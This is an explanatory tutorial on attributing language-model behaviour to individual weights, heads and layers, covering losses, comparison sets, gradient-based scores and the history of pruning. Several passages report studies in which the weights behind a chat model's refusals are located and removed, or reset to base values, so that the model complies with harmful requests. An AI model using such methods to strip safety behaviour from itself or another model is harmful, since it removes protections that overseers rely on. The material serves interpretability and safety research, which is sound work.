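# Attributing language model behaviour to individual weights, heads and layers

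## What it means to attribute behaviour to weights

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output for a given text depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Weight attribution is the attempt to trace a behaviour, such as reciting a passage of training text or refusing a request, to particular weights. The usual procedure scores each weight by how much the behaviour depends on it, then combines the scores to describe the larger parts of the model that the weights belong to.

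### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but have separate weights. A transformer usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Each part of each layer then takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

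A layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and only here does information pass from one token to another. Take the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", which Jurafsky and Martin use. At the token "it", a head can fetch information from the stream at "chicken". Four matrices do the work:

- The query matrix $W_Q$ multiplies the vector at the current token, and the key matrix $W_K$ multiplies the vectors at that token and all earlier ones. Comparing the query with each key determines how strongly the head draws on each token.
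- The value matrix $W_V$ extracts what the head will carry over from those tokens, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the result into a vector of length $d$ that the head adds to the stream.

Software often stores the output matrices of all heads as one large block. Elhage and colleagues show that using this block is equivalent to running the heads separately and adding their results, so each head's slice of the block can have its own entry on a map.

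The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) processes each token separately. Its first matrix expands the stream vector into a longer list, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the list back to length $d$. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, with its own column in the first matrix and its own row in the second.

Before each part, a normalisation step rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Some versions also add a learned offset. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can fold these weights into the matrix that follows without changing what the model computes. How importance divides between a gain and the row of weights it scales therefore depends partly on how the model is written down.

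A layer with the dimensions of the original 2017 transformer ($d = 512$, eight heads, 2,048 neurons) has about a million weights in its attention heads, two million in its MLP and two thousand in its normalisation gains and offsets. Each head's query matrix has 32,768 weights. The same arithmetic gives a total of about 175 billion weights for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and $d = 12{,}288$.

### Weights and activations

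An activation is a value that the model computes while processing a particular input, such as a residual stream vector, a query or a neuron's output. The weights, by contrast, are the same for every prompt and at every token position. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model applies each MLP weight 1,000 times, and a single score for that weight has to cover all of those uses.

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. An instruction that adds 5 to x and stores the result in y means little to someone who does not know what x and y are. Likewise, each weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, and Olah concludes that nobody can understand the weight without understanding both activations.

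### Loss, gradient and ablation

The loss measures how badly the model predicted a given text. For one token it is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is near 0 when the model confidently predicts the right token, and 0.69 when it gives that token a probability of 0.5. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and researchers can compute them in the same way to study the finished model. Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers set part of the model to zero and run it again to measure the change in loss.

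A model with two weights is enough to show all three. It chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s = ua + vb$. The weights are $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, and the activations $a$ and $b$ depend on the input.

| Activations | Loss | Loss with $u = 0$ | Loss with $v = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 0$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| $a = 0,\ b = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

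On the first input, ablating $u$ reduces the model to guessing. Ablating $v$ does nothing, although $v$ is the larger weight, because it multiplies an activation of zero. The gradient for $u$ is −0.12, meaning that a slightly larger $u$ would lower the loss, and the gradient for $v$ is exactly 0. But a gradient is only the slope at one point. Extending the slope for $u$ in a straight line to $u = 0$ gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.24, when the true rise is 0.57. Most practical scores rely on an estimate of this kind because ablating each weight separately would mean running the model billions of times.

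### Scores and maps

The work produces a full list of importance scores, one per weight, and a component map, which combines the scores into one number for each head, matrix or layer.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) presents an early map of this sort for GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. The researchers had found 442 paragraphs for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. Their map has 12 rows, one per layer, and 50 columns, for the four matrices of each of the 12 heads plus the two MLP matrices. Each cell holds the largest absolute gradient of any weight in that matrix. Memorisation was spread over many layers and components, but the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out.

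Such a map shows which parameters a behaviour depends on. A separate test is needed to show whether those parameters are useful for editing, and Stoehr and colleagues ran one. They trained the model to forget memorised paragraphs, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text than training all the weights did, and it disturbed other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% of weights did not work at all.

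A behaviour can depend on a very small fraction of a model's weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored weights by their contribution to harmful answers and set the top ones to zero, sparing those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of eight billion, sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests, even under jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). Most general abilities stayed largely intact. The removed weights don't produce harmful answers on their own, however. When the researchers kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, because the behaviour also depends on much of the model's general language machinery.

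Researchers also use weight scores to find out what changed during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The natural intervention here is to restore a weight to its value before fine-tuning. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, with the base model Meta made it from. Restoring a well-chosen 1% of the weights to their base values removed the chat model's refusals but preserved its other capabilities.

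### Why score weights at all

Most interpretability research studies activations because they carry the information about the current input. The standard experiment, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input and measures the change in output. The researcher must choose the token position to intervene at and the other input that supplies the replacement. Ferrando and colleagues list the effort of designing these matched inputs among the method's main drawbacks. For a behaviour like "answers harmful requests", which has no fixed wording or length, it is hard even to define a matched input.

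Orgad and colleagues work on weights because a weight set to zero is zero for every prompt and at every position. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to choose prompts or positions for the intervention, and can test the changed model on any input. The change also persists, which is useful for model editing. But the scores still depend on which examples and loss the experimenter chooses, and a poor choice there does as much damage as a badly matched pair of prompts.

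A more ambitious argument for studying weights is that they are a finite description of what the model does on every possible input, while the set of those inputs is astronomically large. Olah compares this to reverse-engineering software, where people read the code instead of trying every input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that popular methods for explaining activations fit a simpler substitute function to the model's internal steps. Because the substitute is hard to relate back to the actual weights, it gives little guidance on how to make a precise edit or on what the model will do with a different kind of text.

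That is an argument for studying parameters, though not necessarily for scoring them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues break each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices because they doubt that heads and neurons are the natural parts of a model. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the attention-layer pieces they found typically spanned several heads. Everyone in this debate still has to consider activations. *Weights Read and Write Features (2026)* describes components made of weights by the activation features they take as input and produce as output, which is close to Olah's requirement.

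### What a weight score leaves out

A weight score does not show on which inputs the weight matters. In the two-weight example, averaging the effect of ablation over the two inputs gives similar scores, 0.28 for $u$ and 0.32 for $v$, even though the two weights never matter on the same input.

To find where individual weights matter, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed one MLP weight at a time and compared the model's predictions with and without it at every token of a body of text. For one weight, the affected tokens clustered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". They then had a language model write a short rule for where each weight matters and checked the rule on fresh text. In two models whose training had forced nearly all weights to zero, about 15% and 10% of the remaining weights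 had a rule that held up reliably. In two ordinary dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. So in dense models, which are the kind people actually use, a short rule can seldom describe when a weight matters, even given a full record of its effects.

Stoehr and colleagues used the weights to find where a model may store memorised text, and the input tokens to find when the model draws on it. Replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of one prompt, disrupted 45 of the 50 tokens that the model would otherwise have recited. Attribution to weights could not have identified that word, because the weights are the same for every token. Gradients with respect to activations vary by token and came closer to identifying such words. For head 2 in layer 1, they were large at distinctive words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe".

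### Origins in pruning

Scoring the parts of a network by what happens without them is much older than language models, and comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network to make it smaller or better at generalising. *Skeletonization*, which Mozer and Smolensky presented at a 1988 conference in Denver, defined the relevance of a neuron as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Computing this directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every neuron, so they approximated it with a derivative. They wanted to understand networks as well as trim them, and one of their toy problems shows why the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. The network had four inputs and needed only input A to answer perfectly. After training, the average connection strength was 3.15 from A and 0.83 from input C, but removing A raised the error by 5.36, while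 removing C raised it by 0.06.

They noted that the same procedure would work on single connections. The following year Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the training objective when the weight is deleted, and estimated it from second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the error. In a network of 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits, the estimates matched the measured change for roughly the first 800 deletions. After that the error grew faster than predicted, partly because the method treats each deletion as independent of the others. Le Cun and colleagues also charted the saliency of all 10,000 parameters of an earlier digit network, in effect producing a component map. To their surprise, large groups of parameters were expendable. They removed an entire layer, halving the parameter count, and the network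 misclassified fewer test digits than before. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for interactions between weights and reported that both the earlier saliency method and pruning by size often remove the wrong weights.

Pruning reached transformers in 2019, when two groups found that a model could lose a good share of its attention heads with little harm. Ferrando and colleagues credit those results with starting the research into which components do what. Pruning for efficiency ranks weights by importance and removes the lowest, whose loss has no noticeable effect. Attribution is mostly a matter of looking at the top of such a ranking instead. Orgad and colleagues used a pruning score from 2019 to find the weights that one behaviour most depends on.

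## Choosing the examples, the loss and the comparison set

To score weights for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, researchers must first express the behaviour as a number by choosing example texts that show it and a loss that rises when it weakens. They usually also need a comparison set of other tasks, because many of the weights that matter for refusal also matter for writing any sentence.

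### Turning a behaviour into a loss

The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response given a prompt. For a response of $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The model takes the prompt as input, but the loss includes only its predictions of the response tokens. If it gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.81. Dividing the sum by $n$, the number of response tokens, as Stoehr and colleagues do, stops long responses from outweighing short ones. This loss suits any behaviour that a sample of text can show, such as reciting a passage, refusing a request or working through a problem.

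The tokens don't pull equally on the gradient. A model first gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. For a token of probability $p$, the gradient with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial w} = (1-p)\,(\bar{g}_{\text{other}} - g_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $g_{\text{correct}}$ is the rate at which $w$ raises the correct token's logit and $\bar{g}_{\text{other}}$ is the average rate for all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, the factor $1-p$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.01. The scores will mostly reflect the middle token, the one the model was unsure about.

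When the behaviour is a choice between two fixed tokens, the difference between their logits is often a better measure:

$$\Delta = z_A - z_B = \log \frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

Take the text "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". Suppose that weight $g$ makes verbs in general more likely at this point and that weight $h$ carries the information that "keys" is plural. With made-up probabilities:

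| | $p(\text{are})$ | $p(\text{is})$ | NLL of "are" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| $g$ set to zero | 0.30 | 0.015 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| $h$ set to zero | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

$g$ matters about twice as much as $h$ when measured by NLL, but not at all when measured by logit difference. The logit difference result is the right one for someone studying grammatical number. Logit difference suits agreement, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice, where the two answers compete at the same position. However, $\Delta$ can stay at 3.0 while both probabilities fall towards zero, so a model can score well even if it has stopped producing verbs altogether.

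Whole responses can be compared in a similar way. *NLSR* (2024) scores weights on examples that each contain a prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one. The logit difference extends naturally to $\log p(\text{response}_1 \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{response}_2 \mid \text{prompt})$. This is a rougher measure, because after the first token that differs the model is predicting from two different texts, and because longer responses tend to have lower probability whatever their content.

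### Holding other behaviour fixed

Neither loss contains anything about what the model should keep doing. The contrastive objective of Stoehr and colleagues does. It combines a memorised paragraph, which the model should forget, with a batch of control paragraphs on which it should stay as it was:

$$C(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}(\text{target}; \theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}) \text{ on the controls}.$$

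Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. Lowering $C$ raises the loss on the target. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

with the sum running over all possible next tokens $v$. For replacing a text instead of erasing it, Stoehr and colleagues change the first term so that training lowers the loss on an alternative continuation.

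The controls have no influence on scores computed from the gradient of $C$ at the original weights. The KL divergence is zero there and can't be negative, so its slope is also zero, and the gradient of $C$ is the target gradient with its sign reversed. The divergence shrinks faster than the change in predictions. If the model originally split its predictions 0.6 to 0.4, moving to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.020, but moving half as far, to 0.55 and 0.45, gives only 0.005. When the model is retrained, the controls start to matter after the first step. Stoehr and colleagues found that maps from this objective and from the plain loss looked alike, with the same value matrix standing out in both.

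So the contrastive objective suits editing, where training takes many steps. When scores are computed in a single step, the control examples have to be used differently, usually by scoring them separately.

### The set difference

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, wanted the weights that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. Removing the weights with the highest scores on refusals did destroy the refusals, but it also dragged average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Their remedy was to rank every weight twice, on target examples and on a comparison set of ordinary instructions, and to keep

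$$S(p, q) = S^{\text{target}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{comparison}}(p),$$

that is, the top $q$ per cent on the target that are not in the top $p$ per cent on the comparison set.

An example with ten weights and made-up scores can illustrate the choice of comparison set. The target behaviour is refusing harmful requests. One possible comparison set contains answers to everyday questions, and another contains apologies such as "sorry, we're closed today".

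| Weight | Refusals | Everyday answers | Apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| $w_2$ | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| $w_3$ | 7.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| $w_4$ | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| $w_5$ | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $w_6$ | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| $w_7$ | 3.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| $w_8$ | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| $w_9$ | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $w_{10}$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With $q = 30\%$, the target list is $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The top 30% for everyday answers is $w_7$, $w_1$ and $w_3$, so only $w_2$ survives. Other settings give other answers:

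| $q$ | $p$ | Comparison set | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | Everyday answers | $w_1, w_2, w_3$ |
| 30% | 20% | Everyday answers | $w_2, w_3$ |
| 30% | 30% | Everyday answers | $w_2$ |
| 50% | 30% | Everyday answers | $w_2, w_4, w_5$ |
| 30% | 30% | Apologies | $w_3$ |
| 50% | 30% | Apologies | $w_3, w_5$ |
| 50% | 30% | Both | $w_5$ |

Raising $q$ includes more weights, and raising $p$ removes more. The comparison set determines which kinds of weight are removed. At 30% and 30%, the two comparison sets leave results with no weight in common. Everyday answers contain few apologies, so $w_2$, which mostly serves apologetic phrasing, is mistaken for a refusal weight. Only $w_5$ survives both comparison sets, and it ranked fifth on the target. The most important weight for refusing, $w_1$, is removed almost everywhere because it is important for everything else too. The set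 difference finds weights that are distinctive of a behaviour, and these can differ greatly from the weights most important for it.

The two lists overlap considerably in real models. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues found that $p = q = 1\%$ left 0.63% of the model's weights on the refusal list, so roughly a third of the top refusal weights were also top weights for ordinary instructions. Raising $p$ to 2% left 0.46%. Their most effective settings had $p$ and $q$ close together, between 3 and 9%. With both at 5%, removing the remaining 2.41% of weights from the model made it comply with 92% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and accuracy was 0.51. Orgad and colleagues, looking for weights behind harmful answers, used far smaller thresholds and a much more cautious ratio of $p$ to $q$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%, and in their two larger models $p$ was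 ten times $q$.

Both groups searched over many settings and kept those that changed the target behaviour most without harming other abilities too much. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, looked for the highest accuracy on trivia questions among settings that pushed a harmfulness score below 0.1 on 100 held-out requests. The size of the final set therefore depends partly on that search, so it is not a count of the weights that a behaviour uses.

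The results also depend on which weights are ranked against each other. Wei and colleagues rank within each row of a weight matrix, a practice from pruning for efficiency. This selects a fixed share of top weights from every row, even in a head that has nothing to do with refusing. Ranking across a whole matrix or the whole model allows the top weights to cluster, which is the pattern someone mapping components is looking for.

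### Which tokens to score

Using the NLL also requires choosing which tokens of the response to count. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows why counting only the final answer is a poor choice for a model that reasons step by step, even though the final answer is what people check. The model has usually already stated the answer in its reasoning, so it only has to copy it.

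Mishra tested four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Two were Qwen2.5 instruction-following models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were models of the same sizes that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Mishra scored each attention head by replacing the head's output with its average and measuring the rise in NLL separately on three sets of tokens: the final answer with the reasoning in view, the final answer with the reasoning deleted, and the reasoning itself.

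When the reasoning was in the context, the negative log-likelihood of the answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so there was almost no loss to attribute. Deleting the reasoning raised it by 1.24 to 1.65. In the two models trained on R1's output, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance, and the ranking of the remaining heads was close to arbitrary.

Mishra then removed the heads with the lowest scores and measured accuracy on more than 500 new problems. In the small R1-trained model (40 of 336 heads removed), accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower with the answer-token ranking than with the reasoning-token ranking. In the small Qwen model (44 heads removed), it was 32.2 points lower. The answer-token ranking gave lower accuracy in all five repetitions for both models. The gap was 20.5 points in one 7B model (95% interval −7.4 to 38.4) and −1.1 points in the other,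 but these results are too noisy to support a conclusion. The accuracy finding therefore holds for two small models on one kind of problem, although the answer-token loss collapsed in all four models.

Mishra recommends scoring the reasoning tokens. Deleting the reasoning and scoring only the answer makes the loss sizeable again, but pruning by the resulting ranking was just as damaging, with gaps of 27.6 and 35.9 points in the small models. This makes sense because a model that has to answer immediately is doing a different task from one that reasons first.

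Mishra's head scores come from ablation, but the gradient formula suggests that gradient-based scores would have the same problem. At a loss of 0.0002, the factor $1-p$ is also about 0.0002, some 2,500 times smaller than for a token with a predicted probability of 0.5. A small gradient could still rank weights correctly if it reflected the right process, but here it reflects copying. Switching to a logit difference would make the scores larger, but they would still reflect copying.

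For refusals, by contrast, scoring a few tokens is enough. Wei and colleagues scored weights once on entire refusals and once on only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The set differences from the two versions gave much the same trade-off between refusals and accuracy. The tokens to score are those that determine the response, which are the first few words of a refusal but the whole of the working in a maths answer.

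### How far the result depends on the examples

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested the set difference. If a model has a definite set of refusal weights, different collections of harmful requests should all lead to it. They prepared ten collections of 128 requests with refusals and used a gradient-based score to produce a list of weights for each. They then divided the number of weights on all ten lists by the number on at least one, which would give 1 if the lists were identical.

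For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.29 for the top 1% lists and 0.42 for the top 9% lists. Ten random lists would share almost nothing, so these lists do have a common core, but much of it was general-purpose. When Li and colleagues subtracted the top 2% for ordinary instructions from the top 1% lists, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Across all the thresholds they tried on this model, the overlap after subtraction was between 0.17 and 0.24.

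Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since 128 examples is not many. The content of the examples also matters. When each collection covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime, collections with more similar requests gave more similar lists. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was between 0.51 and 0.77 for the two weight-level scores that Li and colleagues tested. Different lists can still have similar effects. Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights chosen using one type of harm also reduced harmful answers of other types. It is safer to treat the particular weights on a list as provisional, even when removing them has a reliable effect.

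### How many examples, and of what kind

Published studies mostly use a few hundred examples. Orgad and colleagues found that a comparison set of 412 examples worked better than one of 128 and that larger sets brought no meaningful gain, but they call this analysis preliminary and give no figures. They avoided target sets of fewer than 50 examples because these often led to pruning that damaged the model's general abilities. Averaging over 412 examples instead of 128 cuts the random error in each score by a little under half. This is especially important here because picking the top 0.001% of billions of noisy averages favours weights that scored high by luck.

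Each repetition of Mishra's experiment computed the scores on a new set of 128 correctly solved problems, and this resampling was the main source of variation. The gap in accuracy between the two rankings had a standard deviation across repetitions of 6 to 10 points in the small models and 17 to 21 in the large ones. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) limit the influence of unusual examples by splitting 128 to 256 problems per task into three to five groups, scoring the attention heads on each group and taking the median. In their development runs, using three groups instead of one made the rankings noticeably more stable, while using five added little. When they replaced the reasoning problems with a similar amount of Wikipedia text, the pruned models predicted text about as well but tended to do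 worse on maths and science questions.

The format of the text can also affect the scores. Chat models normally receive a conversation wrapped in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Orgad and colleagues found that scoring worked substantially better on raw text without the markers, for both the target and the comparison set, even though chat models normally perform best with the template. They suspect that the template draws the scores towards weights that process the markers. That is plausible, since the markers are the same in every example while the content varies, so the markers' effect survives averaging. But again they report no figures, and the finding concerns only one method, so a new study would do well to try both formats.

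The responses can come from the model being studied or from a dataset. Wei and colleagues collected refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat itself. Orgad and colleagues had a jailbroken version of each model write the harmful answers, but used the dataset's reference answers for the comparison set. A model predicts its own phrasing well, so less of the gradient reflects style. Reference answers have the advantage of being the same for every model. If only the target responses are model-written, weights that support the model's own style could rank high on the target set and low on the comparison set, and so remain in the set difference. Most general abilities survived Orgad and colleagues' pruning, which suggests that such weights were not a large part of the result. This literature seems to lack a direct comparison of model-written and reference responses.

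The example answers can come from a model other than the one under study. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights behind a behaviour that a model had not yet learned. They trained a copy of the model on bad advice, had the copy answer 1,000 new prompts, and scored the original model's weights on those answers.

### When a closer comparison leaves nothing distinctive

A comparison set that resembles the target more closely removes more of what the two have in common, and sometimes little is left. Mishra tried to isolate reasoning by subtracting each component's score on a matched baseline from its score on real reasoning, whereas the set difference uses only ranks. One baseline was the same reasoning in shuffled order, which keeps the length and the kinds of token but destroys the argument. The resulting "reasoning-specific" ranking of heads still largely agreed with the ranking without subtraction.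 In an earlier comparison with a looser baseline, the two rankings differed about as much as "reasoning-specific" rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other.

Among MLP neurons, ablating the top 1% by the reasoning-specific score raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.42, against 0.70 for the top 1% by the plain score. The plain score is therefore clearly the better choice for protecting reasoning while shrinking a model. The result is weaker evidence against using the reasoning-specific score for attribution, because a method that deliberately leaves out shared components should raise the loss less. A more serious problem would be if multi-step reasoning has few components of its own, because then no comparison set could find many.

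## Scoring weights with gradients

Ablating billions of weights one at a time is impractical, so researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of all the ablations together, as *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) does. The estimates can be badly wrong, though in fairly predictable ways.

### Estimating the effect of a zero

Hold every weight fixed except one, $w$, and treat the loss as a function $L(w)$. A Taylor expansion approximates this function near the weight's current value from its slope and curvature:

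$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} h\,\delta^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $h$ is the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero means moving it by $\delta = -w$, so

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -w g + \tfrac{1}{2} h w^2.$$

The right-hand side is the predicted rise in loss. The expansion leaves out terms in $w^3$ and higher powers, so the prediction tends to get worse as the weight gets larger.

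A model with two weights shows what each term contributes. Its output is $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, so $y = 2$. The loss is $L = \frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, where $t$ is the target. For each weight, the gradient is $y - t$ and the second derivative is 1. Because the loss is quadratic, the formula with both terms is exact, and any error in a score comes from a term it omits.

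| Score | Formula | $w_1$, $t=2$ | $w_2$, $t=2$ | $w_1$, $t=1$ | $w_2$, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | $\lvert g \rvert$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed score | $w g$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| SNIP | $\lvert w g \rvert$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\frac{1}{2} h w^2$ | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Both terms | $-wg + \frac{1}{2} h w^2$ | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Measured rise in loss | $L(0) - L(w)$ | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

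When $t = 2$, the model's output is exactly right and the loss is at its minimum. The gradient is zero there, so every score based on the gradient alone is zero. Yet setting $w_1$ to zero changes the output to −1 and raises the loss by 4.5.

With $t = 1$ the output is too high, so reducing $w_1$ a little does lower the loss. The first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate until $w_1$ reaches zero, which gives a predicted drop of 3. In fact the loss falls only until $w_1$ reaches 2, where the output hits the target, and then rises, ending 1.5 higher than it started. The estimate is close for a small step. If $w_1$ is cut by 10%, the predicted drop in loss is 0.30 and the actual drop is about 0.26.

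### Gradient size

The simplest score, $|g|$, ranks weights by roughly how much the loss would change if each moved by the same small amount. It suits choosing which weights to retrain, because training moves weights in small steps. Stoehr and colleagues used it this way in their unlearning experiment, keeping the same weights selected for all ten training steps.

The gradient alone predicts the effect of ablation poorly. A weight that is already zero can have a large gradient, although zeroing it again changes nothing. The score also depends on how the model is parameterised. Doubling a normalisation gain and halving the weights it feeds leaves the model's function unchanged but doubles the gradients for those weights. The products $wg$ and $hw^2$ stay the same.

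Gradient sizes are also hard to compare between behaviours. Stoehr and colleagues found larger gradients for paragraphs that the model had not memorised, because the model gave them a lower probability. The informative difference was in how the gradients were distributed over the layers.

### Weight times gradient

Multiplying by the weight turns the gradient into an estimate of the effect of removal. Lee and colleagues derive the product by attaching a switch $c$ to each weight, so that the network uses $cw$ in place of $w$. The weight is present at $c = 1$ and gone at $c = 0$. By the chain rule,

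$$\left.\frac{\partial L(cw)}{\partial c}\right|_{c=1} = w g.$$

The gradient $g$ measures how the loss responds when a weight $w$ changes by a small fixed amount, whereas $wg$ measures how it responds when the weight changes by a small percentage.

The SNIP score is the absolute value, $|wg|$. Lee and colleagues also divide it by the total over all weights, which doesn't affect the ranking. They designed the score for pruning a randomly initialised network before training. They dropped the sign because a connection with a strong effect in either direction was worth keeping, since training could still adjust it.

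That reason does not apply to a finished model, but the formula can still be used on one. It needs no retraining, which made it attractive for interpretability. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses it to find the part of an image-recognition network that produces a particular feature. Orgad and colleagues adapted this older score for their 2026 study of harmful answers.

The researchers' main change was to restore the sign of the score $wg$ for the target behaviour. If $wg$ is negative on harmful answers, zeroing the weight should make those answers less likely, so the weight supports them. Weights with positive scores suppress harmful answers, and the researchers did not change those weights.

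Negative scores tend to be more reliable than positive ones. If the loss curves upwards all the way from the weight's current value to zero, it lies above the straight line used for the first-order estimate, so zeroing a weight with a negative score raises the loss by at least the predicted amount. In the example with $t = 1$, the score of −1 for $w_2$ predicts a rise of 1, and the true rise is 1.5. A positive score predicts a fall, but the loss may rise instead, as it does for $w_1$. The loss of a language model need not curve upwards everywhere, so the guarantee for negative scores does not always hold.

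### Curvature and Optimal Brain Damage

The score in *Optimal Brain Damage*, $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, keeps the term that SNIP discards and discards the one that SNIP keeps. Le Cun and colleagues reached it through three assumptions:

- Training has finished, so the gradient is zero.
- The loss is close to quadratic, so higher powers don't matter.
- The effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects.

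At $t = 2$ the score is exact. At $t = 1$ the score for $w_1$ is nine times the score for $w_2$, although zeroing either weight changes the loss by the same amount. The first assumption fails here, and it will usually fail in attribution. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text, and there is no reason for the gradient to be zero on 400 harmful answers, especially if later training taught the model to avoid them. Anyone who computes $h$ for a chosen behaviour should therefore keep the gradient term too.

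The curvature term can noticeably improve an estimate. In the small two-token classifier described earlier, adding it raises the predicted effect of ablating $u$ from 0.24 to 0.45, and the true effect is 0.57.

In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) tested whether this improves the ranking of weights by comparing four scores on three image classifiers. They removed the lowest-scoring weights in 140 rounds, recomputing the scores each time, until 95.6% of the weights were gone (98.85% in the smallest network). The table gives the resulting change in training loss, averaged over five runs, with the best setting of a penalty on large steps.

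| Network | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | First-order | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet18 | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The first-order score did nearly as well as the one with both terms, with less computation. *Optimal Brain Damage* did worse partly because the network was not retrained between rounds, so it drifted away from the loss minimum that the method assumes. Removing weights in many small rounds greatly affected all three loss-based scores.

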